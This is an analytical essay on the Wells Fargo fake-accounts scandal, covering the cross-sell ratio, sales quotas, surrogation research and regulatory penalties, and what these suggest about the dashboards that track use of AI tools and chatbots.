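# Wells Fargo's cross-selling metric and what it shows about the dashboards of organisations that deploy AI

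## What happened at Wells Fargo, and what AI dashboards count

Between 2002 and 2016, branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, opened millions of accounts and cards in customers' names without proper permission. Some forged signatures, and some moved customers' money without telling them. Throughout this period the bank promised to sell people only what they needed, but it managed its branches by how many products they sold.

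Many organisations manage by counts like this, and artificial intelligence (AI) has added new ones. Employers count how often their staff use AI tools, and AI companies count how often people return to a chatbot and whether they liked its answers. People who have studied Wells Fargo disagree about why things went wrong there, and whether the case is a warning for these organisations depends partly on the answer. Some think managers came to treat the number as if it were the strategy, a mistake that researchers call surrogation. Others blame sales targets that bankers could not reach honestly, or the executives and directors who should have intervened.

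### The promise and the two numbers

The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Its strategy was cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, such as a credit card to someone with a checking account. Tayan notes in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* that customers with several products were much more profitable, and that the bank could make better lending decisions about people it knew more about. Customers with several products were also less likely to leave.

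The bank publicly described this selling as "needs-based". In its 2012 statement of values it wrote, "We start with what the customer needs." As late as March 2016 Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, told an analyst that the bank cross-sold only products that customers "value and will use". The fullest record of the bank's promises and conduct is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which refers to Tolstedt as "Executive A" and which Wells Fargo accepted as true when it settled with the US government in 2020.

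Wells Fargo could not measure customers' needs directly, so it used a proxy metric, a number tracked in place of the thing itself. Its proxy was the cross-sell ratio, the average number of Wells Fargo products per retail household. The bank published the ratio for investors and cited its growth as proof that the strategy worked. The ratio included every open product, whether or not anyone used it. The bank usually closed empty checking accounts within 90 days, which removed them from the count. But a debit card that had never been used could stay in the count for up to four years, and debit cards were the largest category.

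Branch staff worked to a different number, a sales goal for how many products a branch or a banker had to sell in a day, a quarter or a year. A former manager in the Pacific Northwest told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that each teller had to produce at least 100 sales a quarter, either directly or by sending customers to a banker. Regional bosses also passed down daily quotas.

The cross-sell ratio measures how many products each household holds at a given time, while the sales goals measure how many products staff sell over a period. Accounts of the scandal often conflate the two. Suppose a branch has 1,000 households that hold 6,000 products between them, a ratio of 6. To reach 6.1 by the end of the year, the branch needs 100 more open products than it started with. If customers close 900 during the year, staff have to sell 1,000. Investors would see only the 0.1 rise in the ratio, although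 bankers had to make 1,000 sales to achieve it.

Sales and the ratio of products to households can even move in opposite directions. If a branch has 6,000 products across 1,000 households and a new customer opens a single account, the sale counts in full towards the banker's goal, but the ratio falls from 6 to about 5.995. In May 2016, when an analyst asked Tolstedt why the published ratio was falling, she said that strong growth in checking accounts was bringing in people who start with few products. This effect is real, but the Department of Justice called her answer misleading because she left out that sales were dropping and that low-quality accounts were falling out of the count as the bank closed them.

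### From the merger to the newspaper reports

Cross-selling came to Wells Fargo from Norwest, a Minnesota bank whose chief executive, Richard Kovacevich, had introduced it in the late 1980s. The two banks merged in November 1998 and kept the Wells Fargo name. In *The “King of Cross-Sell” and the Race to Eight*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis (2016) traced the number of products per household through the bank's annual reports from 1998 on, starting at 3.2. In 1999 the bank announced that it was "going for gr-eight", a target of eight products per household, chosen, according to its 2010 annual report, because "it rhymed with 'great'". A year after the announcement, the bank suggested that it could reach the target in about five years.

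The ratio rose every year until 2009, when it reached 5.95. It fell to 5.70 in 2010 only because the bank began to include the customers of Wachovia, a rival it had taken over in 2008, who held fewer products each. By 2014 it had reached 6.17, the highest figure in the annual reports. Wells Fargo's *Diluted EPS of $1.03; Revenue Up 2 Percent from Prior Year* (2016) gives higher figures, 6.25 for the third quarter of 2016 and 6.33 for the same quarter of 2015. The annual report for 2015 gave 6.11 for that year, so the quarterly figures were probably calculated differently. By either method the bank was far ahead of its competitors, but sources differ on how far. The Los Angeles Times reported nearly four times the industry average in 2013, while Tanglis cites a consultancy's figure of 2.71 products per customer at their main bank, which would make Wells Fargo's ratio a little over twice as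 high.

Some of that lead was false, and managers had known about false sales for a long time. In 2002 the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, for what people inside the company already called "gaming". In general, gaming means knowingly raising a measured number without producing what the number is meant to represent. Wells Fargo employees did this in many ways. They forged signatures on account forms. They ordered debit cards in customers' names and made up PINs to activate them, because an active card let them open an online banking profile, which also earned credit. They moved customers' money into new accounts the customers didn't know about, so that the accounts would look real. Some employees entered false phone numbers or email addresses to keep customers from finding out.

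In other cases, customers agreed to products they didn't need. One former manager told the Los Angeles Times that her staff had talked a homeless woman into six checking and savings accounts, with fees of $39 a month, when she needed only one for her disability payments.

The story reached the public through a worker whom the bank had just fired. On 2 October 2013, as American Banker later recounted, an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked the reporter Scott Reckard to check the worker's tip. Within days the paper had confirmed that the bank had dismissed around 30 people in the Los Angeles area. Consumerist's *Wells Fargo Fires Employees For Creating Bogus Accounts In Customers’ Names* (2013) reported the firings and added that some of the customers had known about the accounts and cooperated. In December Reckard published a longer investigation, based on internal sales reports and interviews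 with 35 current and former employees in nine states. He described daily quotas, threats of dismissal and forged paperwork well beyond Los Angeles. Timothy Sloan, then the chief financial officer, told him, "I'm not aware of any overbearing sales culture." In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

### The settlements and the end of both numbers

On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo settled with the City Attorney and two federal agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is the main supervisor of national banks. It agreed to pay $185 million, plus $5 million to compensate customers. The penalty was small by the standards of the years after the financial crisis, but the publicity did much more damage. The share price fell sharply three times afterwards, reducing the company's market value by about $7.8 billion.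 John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, retired on 12 October, and Sloan replaced him.

The bank gave up both numbers within a few months. On 13 September it announced that it would abolish product sales goals in its branches, and the change took effect on 1 October. In January 2017, CNNMoney reported, the bank dropped the ratio from its earnings reports. A new pay plan instead rewarded customer service, customer retention and how often customers used their accounts.

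CNNMoney also reported that customers opened 40 per cent fewer checking accounts in December 2016 than in the same month a year earlier, while the number of customers actively using a checking account rose by 3 per cent. Some of the missing accounts would probably never have been worth much, but the scandal was three months old by then and must also have kept some genuine customers away.

Regulators stayed involved for another decade. In a letter about the bank, House Financial Services Committee Democrats cite the Federal Reserve's announcement of 2 February 2018, which blamed "widespread consumer abuses" and barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance. This restriction, usually known as the asset cap, limited the size of the bank's balance sheet. The Federal Reserve's *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) announced in June 2025 that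 the cap had been lifted but the other requirements remained in place. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended those in March 2026 after deciding that the bank had met every condition.

The largest penalty came in between, in February 2020, when Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle with the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. According to the SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020), $500 million of that was for misleading investors about the cross-sell ratio. The bank had kept presenting the ratio to them as a sign of success when unused, unneeded and unauthorised accounts had inflated it.

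### How many accounts, and how many people

No one knows how many accounts were fake. The best-known figures come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order of September 2016, which relied on the bank's own analysis of the period since January 2011. Tanglis reports that the order listed 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers *may* not have authorised. Headlines combined these into "two million fake accounts", usually omitting that customers may have authorised some of them.

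That word is needed because a fake account and a neglected one can look the same in a database. The Department of Justice describes millions of accounts that received exactly the minimum opening deposit from another account and then had no further activity. Many of these were fraudulent, but some customers open an account, move the minimum into it and forget about it. A search for that pattern will include some legitimate accounts and miss any fraud that doesn't fit it.

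Later estimates are broader and vaguer. In the 2020 settlement, the bank admitted to "millions" of unauthorised or fraudulent products between 2002 and 2016, and to a significant number of others that customers had agreed to but did not need. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* concludes that the full extent will probably never be known, and reports that lawyers for the former executives have criticised the methods used to produce the estimates.

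When the misconduct began is also disputed. Tanglis pointed out in 2016 that the ratio had risen faster before 2011 than after, and asked how much fraud the order had missed. A fast-rising ratio is weak evidence of fraud by itself, since a bank that starts from three products per household can still sell many more honestly. The Bureau replied that the great majority of the unlawful activity dated from 2011 or later. The bank later admitted that gaming went back to at least 2002 and that the problem became much worse from 2010, which fits parts of both views.

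According to Tayan, Wells Fargo claimed that the possibly unauthorised accounts had added at most 0.02 products per household to the published ratio. That may well be right, but it leaves out the products that customers had agreed to and never used. In 2015, the Community Bank's leaders found that as many as one in ten of the products counted had not been used for a year. One tenth of a ratio of 6.1 is about 0.6, thirty times the bank's figure. Not all of that was misconduct, since people also leave cards unused for ordinary reasons.

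The staff figures are firmer. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation over sales practices and dismissed more than 5,300. Almost all of those dismissed worked in branches. Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's former chief risk officer, told American Banker that 5,300 dismissals over five years, in a network of about 6,000 branches, comes to less than one person per branch per year. Her arithmetic is correct, but the figure includes only employees the bank caught, and American Banker adds that executives had taken steps that limited how many employees were flagged for misconduct.

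### Where the executives' cases ended

Tolstedt is the only executive who faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing an OCC examination of the bank's sales practices, and a federal judge gave her three years of probation, six months of home confinement and a $100,000 fine, according to Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*. The OCC separately fined her $17 million and barred her from banking. Stumpf paid the agency $17.5 million and accepted a ban too. The bank's board also penalised senior leaders, whose forfeited, reclaimed and reduced pay came to more than $180 million, according to the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

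The OCC pursued eleven former executives and collected over $43 million. It recovered much less from those who fought the charges. It had ordered two former audit executives to pay $8.5 million between them, but in 2025, while their appeals were pending, it settled for $100,000 from one and $50,000 from the other. Russ Anderson had faced a $10 million penalty and a ban from the industry. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), signed that October, she pays nothing and may work in banking again if she shows the order to any bank that wants to hire her. She admitted none of the allegations. The order sets aside the OCC's earlier decision against her and, under its terms, is not a judgment on the merits. The OCC's earlier findings about her conduct are therefore, for now, accusations that she denies.

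Sloan, who left as chief executive in 2019, later sued the bank for about $34 million in pay he said it had withheld. He lost in a California state court, according to Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*.

### What AI dashboards count

A dashboard is a screen that shows an organisation's chosen numbers and keeps them up to date. Two kinds have spread with AI.

An adoption dashboard shows an employer how much its staff use AI tools. If an insurance company bought an AI assistant for its 400 claims handlers, a manager's dashboard might list, for each team, how many handlers opened the assistant this week, how many queries they typed and how many tokens they used. (AI companies count and bill use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.) The company presumably bought the assistant to settle claims faster and with fewer mistakes, but the dashboard doesn't measure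 speed or mistakes.

A product dashboard shows an AI company how people use its product. A firm with a homework chatbot might track how many pupils open it each day, how many return within a week, and what share of its answers get a thumbs-up. The firm would like to say that pupils learn from the chatbot, but these figures don't show whether they do. A pupil may return because it explained fractions well or because it does her homework for her, and the dashboard records the same return visit in both cases.

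These are proxy metrics, as the cross-sell ratio was, and they are reasonable to watch. An assistant that no one opens is certainly not helping with claims, and a household with six products from one bank is probably benefiting from them. Goodhart's law describes how using such metrics to control behaviour can make them unreliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. The popular version of the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

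A number tracks a goal given how people behave at the time. When people are rewarded for raising the number, they find ways to raise it that they had no reason to try before, few of which help achieve the goal. Wells Fargo gave its bankers credit for an online bill-payment account only if the customer had made a payment from it, which sounds like a sensible test of whether the customer wanted the account. Bankers responded by encouraging customers to make a token payment.

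Goodhart's law also covers cases where nobody is gaming the measure. Gaming is deliberate, as when a claims handler types twenty pointless queries to raise her team's figure. But the engineers at the homework company may, in good faith, keep whichever version of the chatbot earns more thumbs-ups and end up with one that pupils like better but learn less from.

A dashboard's effect also depends on who has to raise the number. An adoption dashboard that a director glances at every few months is closer to the cross-sell ratio as investors saw it. If a manager tells each handler to send thirty queries a week, the same dashboard starts to function like the sales goals. Product dashboards are a less obvious match for either, because the clicks and visits come from customers, who have no quota to meet and no reason to fake anything. The pressure falls on the people who design and train the product.

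## The view that the number took the place of the strategy

On one reading of the scandal, Wells Fargo had a sensible strategy but came to pursue the metric instead. Harris and Tayler (2019), in the Harvard Business Review article *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, say that the bank wanted to build long relationships with its customers and used cross-selling to track its progress. The choice was reasonable, because people who trust their bank tend to bring it more of their business. But employees then tried to raise the number itself, and damaged many of the relationships it was supposed to track.

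Bill Tayler, who teaches at Brigham Young University's business school, coined the term surrogation with two other researchers. He and Michael Harris treat Wells Fargo as an extreme case of it. Richard Cordray, a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, blamed the pay scheme, and others have blamed the sales quotas or a culture that tolerated bad sales. Harris and Tayler answer that a bank that didn't track its sales could not pay bonuses for them, set quotas for them or build a culture around them. They therefore see pay, pressure and culture as symptoms, and measurement as the source of the trouble.

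This shows that the bank could not have failed in quite this way without counting. It doesn't explain why Wells Fargo failed when, as Harris and Tayler themselves say, almost every company has a measurement system like the bank's. Michael Schrage, a research fellow at MIT, objected more bluntly in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*. He compared blaming metrics to blaming speedometers for drunk driving, and thought it made managers look like innocent victims of their own numbers. To answer him, Harris and Tayler need a reason to think that a business measure, unlike a speedometer, can change what the person reading it is trying to do, and they find one in psychology.

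### How a measure replaces a strategy

In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone who wonders whether a candidate would govern well may instead judge whether she speaks well. Harris and Tayler give three conditions for employees to substitute a business measure for a strategy in the same way. The strategy must be fairly abstract, the measure must be concrete and easy to see, and the employee must accept the substitution, at least subconsciously.

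A branch manager could plausibly meet all three. Her job is to build lasting relationships with the households in her town. She can't see a relationship, and she may retire before anyone knows whether these ones lasted, but she can see a report with the number of products per household. When she wonders whether the branch is serving its customers well, she looks at the report, and if the number is up, she feels that it is. This does no harm while the number and the relationships improve together. But a customer may ask her whether he needs his second savings account. If she still has the relationship in mind, she will tell him to close it, and he will probably trust her more afterwards. If she has come to treat the number as the relationship, she will think that closing the account weakens it, and she will sincerely advise him to keep it.

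The manager's sincerity separates surrogation from gaming. A banker who forges a customer's signature understands what the sales count should represent and fakes it anyway. The two problems also need different remedies. Reminding the manager what the number is for might change her advice, but the forger already knows. An auditor might catch the forger but would find nothing irregular in the manager's files.

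Surrogation does more damage the further the measure can diverge from the aim. Harris and Tayler imagine a production manager whose strategy is to make high-quality products. If he measures quality by whether each ball bearing is within 0.0001 millimetres of the right diameter, confusing the measure with the aim may not matter, because a bearing that passes is a good one. If he measures it by how many products customers return, he can improve the figure by offering to handle complaints personally and recording the returns as rework. The cross-sell ratio was a similarly loose measure, because it counted unused products the same as used ones.

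### What the experiments found

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. The results supported their predictions that managers would be most likely to treat a measure as the strategy when their pay depended on a single measure of it, and less likely when it depended on several. For instance, a shop that wants satisfied customers might pay its managers on a survey score alone, or on the score together with complaints and repeat visits. A likely reason for the effect is that several measures of the same thing sometimes give different results, which reminds people that none of them is the thing itself.

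The three researchers' participants went on favouring the measure after the incentive was gone, and even when favouring it cost them money. Greed can't explain this behaviour, which answers the obvious worry that people who chase a measure in such experiments may simply want the money.

Later work doesn't always rule out greed. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 people recruited online to play the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by choosing one of nine ways to treat the water. All nine met the official standard, but a consultant had warned that they might affect quality. Half received a fixed sum worth $5, and the other half received 20 per cent of whatever they saved the plant. Akinyele measured surrogation by the option each person chose, numbered from one to nine. The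 average was 6.98 in the bonus group and 4.56 in the fixed-pay group.

That is a large gap, but people paid a share of the savings had a reason to prefer bigger savings whether or not they had lost sight of the goal of clean water, so the result would look the same if nobody had surrogated. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible, which made no significant difference (6.03 against 5.58). With only 20 people in each combination of pay and culture, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

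Surrogation may not require tying pay to the metric. Harris and Tayler say that the mere presence of a metric is enough to cause some surrogation. If so, an adoption dashboard could mislead the managers who read it even in a company with no bonus or quota tied to it, and companies that have such incentives would reduce the problem by removing them but not end it.

A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, gives some support to the idea that people substitute measures for strategy because measures are concrete. Parts of the brain that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is consistent with surrogation being a mental shortcut that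 people can resist with effort, but the correlation can't show that telling managers to slow down would help.

In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler also tested whether having a say in the strategy reduces surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, the researchers did not find that deliberating about it helped. On this evidence, a company that lets its staff discuss a strategy but chooses it without them shouldn't expect the discussion to reduce surrogation much.

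Harris and Tayler use the hospital group Intermountain Healthcare as an example of how to apply the finding. Most lower back pain goes away by itself in a few weeks, so Intermountain wanted fewer unnecessary scans and operations, and it tracked whether doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending them. A doctor could easily have come to think the aim was to make patients wait. But practising physicians had helped form the strategy, nobody's pay depended on the measure, and the target was 80 per cent, which left room for patients who needed treatment at once. The design is appealing, but the evidence that it worked consists mostly of praise from people at Intermountain, which Tayler had advised. The example also combines several remedies, so it can't show which mattered.

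Researchers agree less about using several measures. *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats each new performance indicator as a new objective, which nearly everything staff do will affect, however weakly. The paper uses this to explain why measuring more can make an organisation perform worse. This is consistent with the 2012 experiments, because a banker judged on sales, complaints and customer retention may be less likely to mistake any one of them for the strategy and still do worse work because he has three things to balance.

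Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, in *Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance*, suggest that surrogation may be useful at the lower levels of an organisation when executives intend it. A teller can act on a well-chosen number more easily than on an instruction to build lifelong relationships. The researchers surveyed 323 middle and upper managers who had used corporate dashboards, and those who thought that their dashboard matched the company's strategy also tended to think that performance had improved. But the survey measured performance as the managers perceived it, and managers who had mistaken the number for the strategy would also report an improvement whenever the number went up.

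### What the bank said its strategy was

The experiments show that people can confuse a measure with a strategy. Whether this happened at Wells Fargo depends first on what the bank's strategy was, and Harris and Tayler's case on that point is weaker than it looks. They say the bank never had a cross-selling strategy, only a cross-selling metric. Their evidence is a line in the bank's third-quarter 2016 earnings report about aligning its "cross-sell metric" with a "strategic focus" on lasting relationships with retail customers.

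That quarter ended three weeks after the settlement that made the scandal national news, when the bank had strong reason to describe cross-selling as a mere metric and relationships as the real aim. According to the Department of Justice, it had told investors in earlier years that cross-selling was its "primary strategy", the "cornerstone" of its business model and the key to its growth. On this evidence, one could object that the number never replaced the strategy, since the bank said it wanted to sell more products to each household, counted products per household, and raised the count.

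I think the objection defeats the claim that there was no cross-selling strategy. But the strategy the bank described to investors was narrower than selling more products. The bank wanted to increase the number of products that customers "utilize" and to offer them the ones that "fulfill their needs". The ratio didn't measure whether customers used or needed the products, so a manager could still mistake the number for the strategy by thinking only of products sold. This version of the surrogation view doesn't assume that the bank forgot some other, nobler strategy.

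The Department of Justice found that Community Bank executives knew many of the products went unused, which counts against this view. In a letter to the SEC in January 2015, and in its annual reports for 2014 and 2015, Wells Fargo described the ratio as a count of products "used" by customers. Someone who had stopped seeing any difference between an open account and a used one could have written that in good faith. But within months of the change in wording, the executives were working on a second measure, "active cross-sell", to count only products in use. They considered publishing it and decided not to, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

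### What people inside the bank knew

The employees who opened the false accounts knew what they were doing. They called it gaming, and they hid it. They sometimes entered false phone numbers to keep the bank's customer satisfaction surveys from reaching customers, which they would have had no reason to do if they had believed the accounts were a sign of a good relationship. Even Harris and Tayler write that employees "rationally responded" to the tracking of daily sales by maximising them, and a rational response to being tracked is different from a subconscious mistake.

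Many managers above them could also tell a good sale from a bad one. In 2012 a member of Tolstedt's senior staff suggested that the bank stop paying incentives for accounts that never received any money and for debit cards that nobody used. In November 2013 another questioned the point of selling more second checking accounts, given "what we know about the quality of those accounts". Some regional executives pressed Tolstedt to base sales on customers' needs instead of volume. The Department of Justice says she was unwilling to make fundamental changes to the sales model.

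The senior leaders who resisted did so because they feared that stricter rules on quality would also reduce sales of products that customers actively used, as Wells Fargo's independent directors found, and not because they thought every account was valuable. One internal investigation, which Harris and Tayler quote, found managers who thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one, and who called the unwanted products "slippage". The calculation was callous, but it required managers to distinguish the number of accounts from their value, whereas someone affected by surrogation would have considered all eleven accounts good.

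Tolstedt is the hardest person to judge because most of the evidence about her thinking comes from other people. She declined, on her lawyers' advice, to be interviewed for the directors' investigation. She had warnings from early on. An investigations manager wrote in 2004 that he wanted her to be "constantly aware of this growing plague". In October 2012 the Community Bank's group risk officer asked a colleague why Tolstedt was preparing a sales plan that they knew was unattainable. The colleague, who ran the checking account and debit card group, replied that Tolstedt was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

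That reply is probably the best evidence that the bank put the number first. It shows that the bank based its plan for what branches had to sell on a statistic for investors, against the judgement of people who knew the products. But it describes someone under pressure to meet a number, who need not have been confused about what the number meant. A chief executive who cuts research to meet an earnings forecast may know exactly what he is giving up. Tolstedt's pay depended partly on growth in the ratio, and investors were watching it, so she had good reasons to protect it even if she never mistook it for customers' welfare.

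The bank also seems to have kept the ratio rising deliberately in 2013. The Community Bank began counting accounts for sending money abroad and didn't tell investors. The ratio grew by 0.11 that year. According to the Department of Justice, 0.04 of this came from the newly counted accounts and 0.07 from products that had been inactive for at least a year. The bank then told investors that cross-sell had reached a record. When it added the money-transfer accounts, it left out the inactive ones, contrary to its usual practice, so the people doing the counting could evidently tell which products customers were using.

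### Where the substitution could have happened

Several steps separated the relationship the bank said it wanted from the quota a banker faced each morning. Executives believed that customers with lasting relationships would buy more of what they needed, and they counted products per household to see whether this was happening. Planners turned the hoped-for growth into annual sales goals, and branch managers turned those into daily ones. A different group handled each step, and the evidence for surrogation varies a good deal between groups.

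This view is weakest when applied to branch staff, because a banker didn't need to believe anything about customer relationships to see that his manager wanted more accounts by the end of the day.

The planners are a better candidate for surrogation. They built each year's goals on growth over the previous year's sales, and the Department of Justice says that Community Bank leaders rarely considered how many of those earlier sales were false. If a branch sold 1,000 products last year, 100 of them fake, and the plan asks for 5 per cent more, its new goal is 1,050. To reach that honestly, it has to increase its real sales from 900 by almost 17 per cent. Setting goals this way treats last year's count as if it were last year's demand. That could be surrogation, but it could also be carelessness or a reluctance to look for false sales.

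Stumpf, the chief executive, may be the best candidate for someone who let the number take the place of the strategy. Wells Fargo's independent directors found that he was slow to question the Community Bank partly because he relied on its decades of success with cross-selling and on good results from surveys of customers and employees. When problems reached him, he blamed a few bad employees. He seems to have read a rising ratio as proof that customers were happy. But he was also badly informed. Tolstedt and her group risk officer kept problems from reaching people outside the division, and some of the customers with most to complain about never received a survey because a banker had changed their phone number. The evidence doesn't settle whether Stumpf misunderstood true reports or made the different mistake of trusting false ones.

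The 2013 experiment on choosing a strategy makes this harder to interpret. If people who choose a strategy are less likely to surrogate, executives should be the least likely to do so and branch staff the most likely, but the evidence from the bank suggests roughly the opposite. This may be partly because Stumpf and Tolstedt hadn't really chosen the strategy either. They had inherited cross-selling from Kovacevich, and it had been company doctrine for years by the time they were in charge.

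Gaming and surrogation may also be hard to separate in practice, because one can lead to the other. Jeremiah Bentley, an accounting researcher, found in an experiment that people who distort their decisions to suit a measure can come to believe in it afterwards, perhaps because it is uncomfortable to act one way and think another. *Let Me Explain!*, published in *Strategic Finance*, reports that asking people to explain their choices in writing reduced both effects. A banker who pushed needless accounts in 2003 and ran a region by 2012 might sincerely have come to think that more accounts meant better service. The evidence doesn't show that this happened to any particular manager, but it would explain how people could come to believe in a number they had once cheated on.

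Surrogation may help explain why people far from the customers believed in the sales model for so long. It does little to explain the forged signatures, because the people who forged them knew what they were doing. In an organisation that uses AI, the people in Stumpf's position are directors who see a chart of rising use but have never watched a claims handler use the assistant. They could misread the chart even if nobody cheated. Whether anyone cheats depends more on what managers demand of claims handlers and whether the handlers can meet those demands honestly.

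## The view that unreachable sales targets caused the fraud

Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded in 2017 that the main cause of the fraud was pressure to meet sales goals, which many branches could not meet honestly. This pressure could explain why so many bankers knowingly opened false accounts, which surrogation does not. The directors thought bonuses contributed but mattered less. The lawyers Karp, Gonzalez and Desai note in *Lessons Learned from the Wells Fargo Sales Practices Investigation Report* that public discussion had focused on employees' incentive pay.

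If bonuses caused the fraud, a bank could expect to stop the forgeries by paying everyone a flat salary, even if it kept its sales goals. If the cause was the goals and what managers did to people who missed them, a flat salary would not be enough.

By about 2010, according to the Department of Justice, people in various parts of the Community Bank thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Many households already had the basic products, and new regulations had made some of them, such as checking accounts, less profitable. The division's leaders still raised the plans almost every year until 2013. From 2012 the bank regularly lowered goals partway through the year, but staff still mostly missed them.

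Some regions could reach the "unreachable" targets. People inside the bank called the plans "50/50 plans" because planners expected only half the regions to succeed. A company can reasonably set a goal that half its regions will miss if it treats a miss as information about demand, but the Community Bank's senior leaders tended to treat a miss as a sign of poor management.

### How managers pressed for sales

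As the bank passed its goals down to regions and branches, it ranked people against one another at each level. Daily and monthly reports called Motivators listed sales rankings down to the district level, and some managers "lived and died by" them. Staff also had scorecards, updated daily, that compared their sales with the plan. In August 2007 Shelley Freeman, who then ran the Los Angeles region, emailed her staff that they ranked fifteenth and had reached 99 per cent of their product goal, and wrote, "I hate numbers that start with 9!"

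Rankings add pressure even when every branch meets its sales goal, because half the branches are always in the bottom half, however much they sell. Freeman came to regret her rankings, and in 2012, after the bank had moved her to Florida, she wrote that in her experience rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good. The bank dropped the Motivator reports in 2014, after regional leaders complained that the reports shamed people.

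The pressure was greatest in January. In 2003 the bank started a campaign called Jump into January, which set higher daily targets for the month. Managers encouraged bankers to list friends and relatives as sales prospects, and some areas allowed no paid time off. Bankers often held back accounts in December to open in January, a practice staff called sandbagging. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in themed costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between the lines to a whiteboard and report a sales figure.

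Many regional leaders complained that the accounts opened in January were poor, and the data support them. From 2008 on, customers put real money into a smaller share of new accounts in January than in an average month. One witness said that Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. In 2013 the bank replaced it with a three-month campaign called Accelerate, which some employees considered little more than a change of name.

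Some senior bankers in Los Angeles and Arizona called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales, and reprimanded those who were behind. Pam Conboy took over Arizona in 2007 and moved it from last to first in the bank's regional sales rankings within two years. Witnesses attributed the rise to both good management and intense pressure. Her region extended the January campaign through the year, with sales drives such as "Fly into February" and "March into March". Tolstedt presented Conboy as a model, and the bank sent other regional leaders to learn her methods.

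Arizona was also one of the two states where bankers most often appeared to have moved customers' money into new accounts. The ranking counted all the accounts Conboy's region sold, so her colleagues couldn't tell from it which of her methods produced good sales and which produced false ones.

### What the bonuses were worth

The bonuses were so small per sale that few people would have forged a signature for them. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, rising to $500 at about eleven a day and $800 at thirteen. A quarter has roughly 60 working days, so going from nine sales a day to eleven meant about 120 more sales for another $250, or about $2 each.

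The average is a little misleading, because the bonus came in steps. A banker who was just short of eleven a day in the last week of the quarter could gain $250 by opening a handful of accounts. The economist Bengt Holmstrom explains the general problem in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018). A salesperson who earns a fixed bonus for passing a monthly target may delay sales once she has passed it or sees that she can't. A flat commission doesn't have this effect, since each sale earns the same whenever she makes it. The bankers who held back accounts in December acted similarly, though they had the January targets to think about as well as their bonuses.

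A banker who missed a sales goal could lose more than the bonus. After 2010 the bank linked performance ratings to the same goals, so a banker who fell short also risked a bad review. Witnesses told the directors' lawyers that managers sometimes transferred or dismissed people for missing goals, although the investigation didn't establish how often. In about 2013 or 2014 the division's human resources department told managers not to dismiss people for this reason.

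### What dismissed employees told investigators

The directors' law firm, Shearman & Sterling, read 1,341 of the bank's investigation files on employees who had resigned or been dismissed between 2008 and 2016. Most of the dismissed employees had admitted misconduct. They often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. One said that everyone knew what the branch manager meant when he said it was late in the day and they needed a certain number of accounts. Another file concerned a branch manager whose husband, brother, father and two daughters had 81 accounts between them.

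Explicit orders from higher up were rare. In nine of the files, employees accused a district manager, one level above the branch, of directing misconduct. Branch staff accused their branch manager much more often. Most of the pressure on branch managers seems to have worked without anyone telling them to break the rules. One district manager warned a new employee to do whatever it took to meet his numbers "unless it was downright unethical".

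The lawyers chose files in which customers had probably been affected and deliberately included a disproportionate number of managers, so the share of these employees who blamed pressure can't be used to estimate the share among everyone who cheated. The employees also had a motive to blame their bosses, since fear of losing a job is a more sympathetic explanation than wanting money. The directors acknowledge this but consider the files consistent with their other evidence. The size of the payouts helps their case, because it doesn't depend on what anyone said after being caught.

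### How misconduct rose and fell

If the goals caused the misconduct, it should have increased as the goals became harder to meet. The bank's investigators received 288 allegations of sales misconduct in the second quarter of 2007 and 1,469 in the fourth quarter of 2013. The workforce changed a great deal in those years, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. The number of people who resigned or lost their jobs as a result rose from 61 to 447 a quarter, roughly a fourfold increase per employee. But the problem was older than these figures. A 2004 memorandum counted 63 gaming cases in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004.

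Allegations then fell to 958 in the first quarter of 2016, after the bank modestly reduced its goals for 2013 and again for 2014. This fits the directors' view, but allegations kept rising during 2013, when the first reduction was already in force. The directors say the goals were still too high to achieve. The peak also came in the quarter when the Los Angeles Times published its articles, which may have prompted employees to report more of what they saw. The bank also increased its monitoring of sales around the time it eased the goals.

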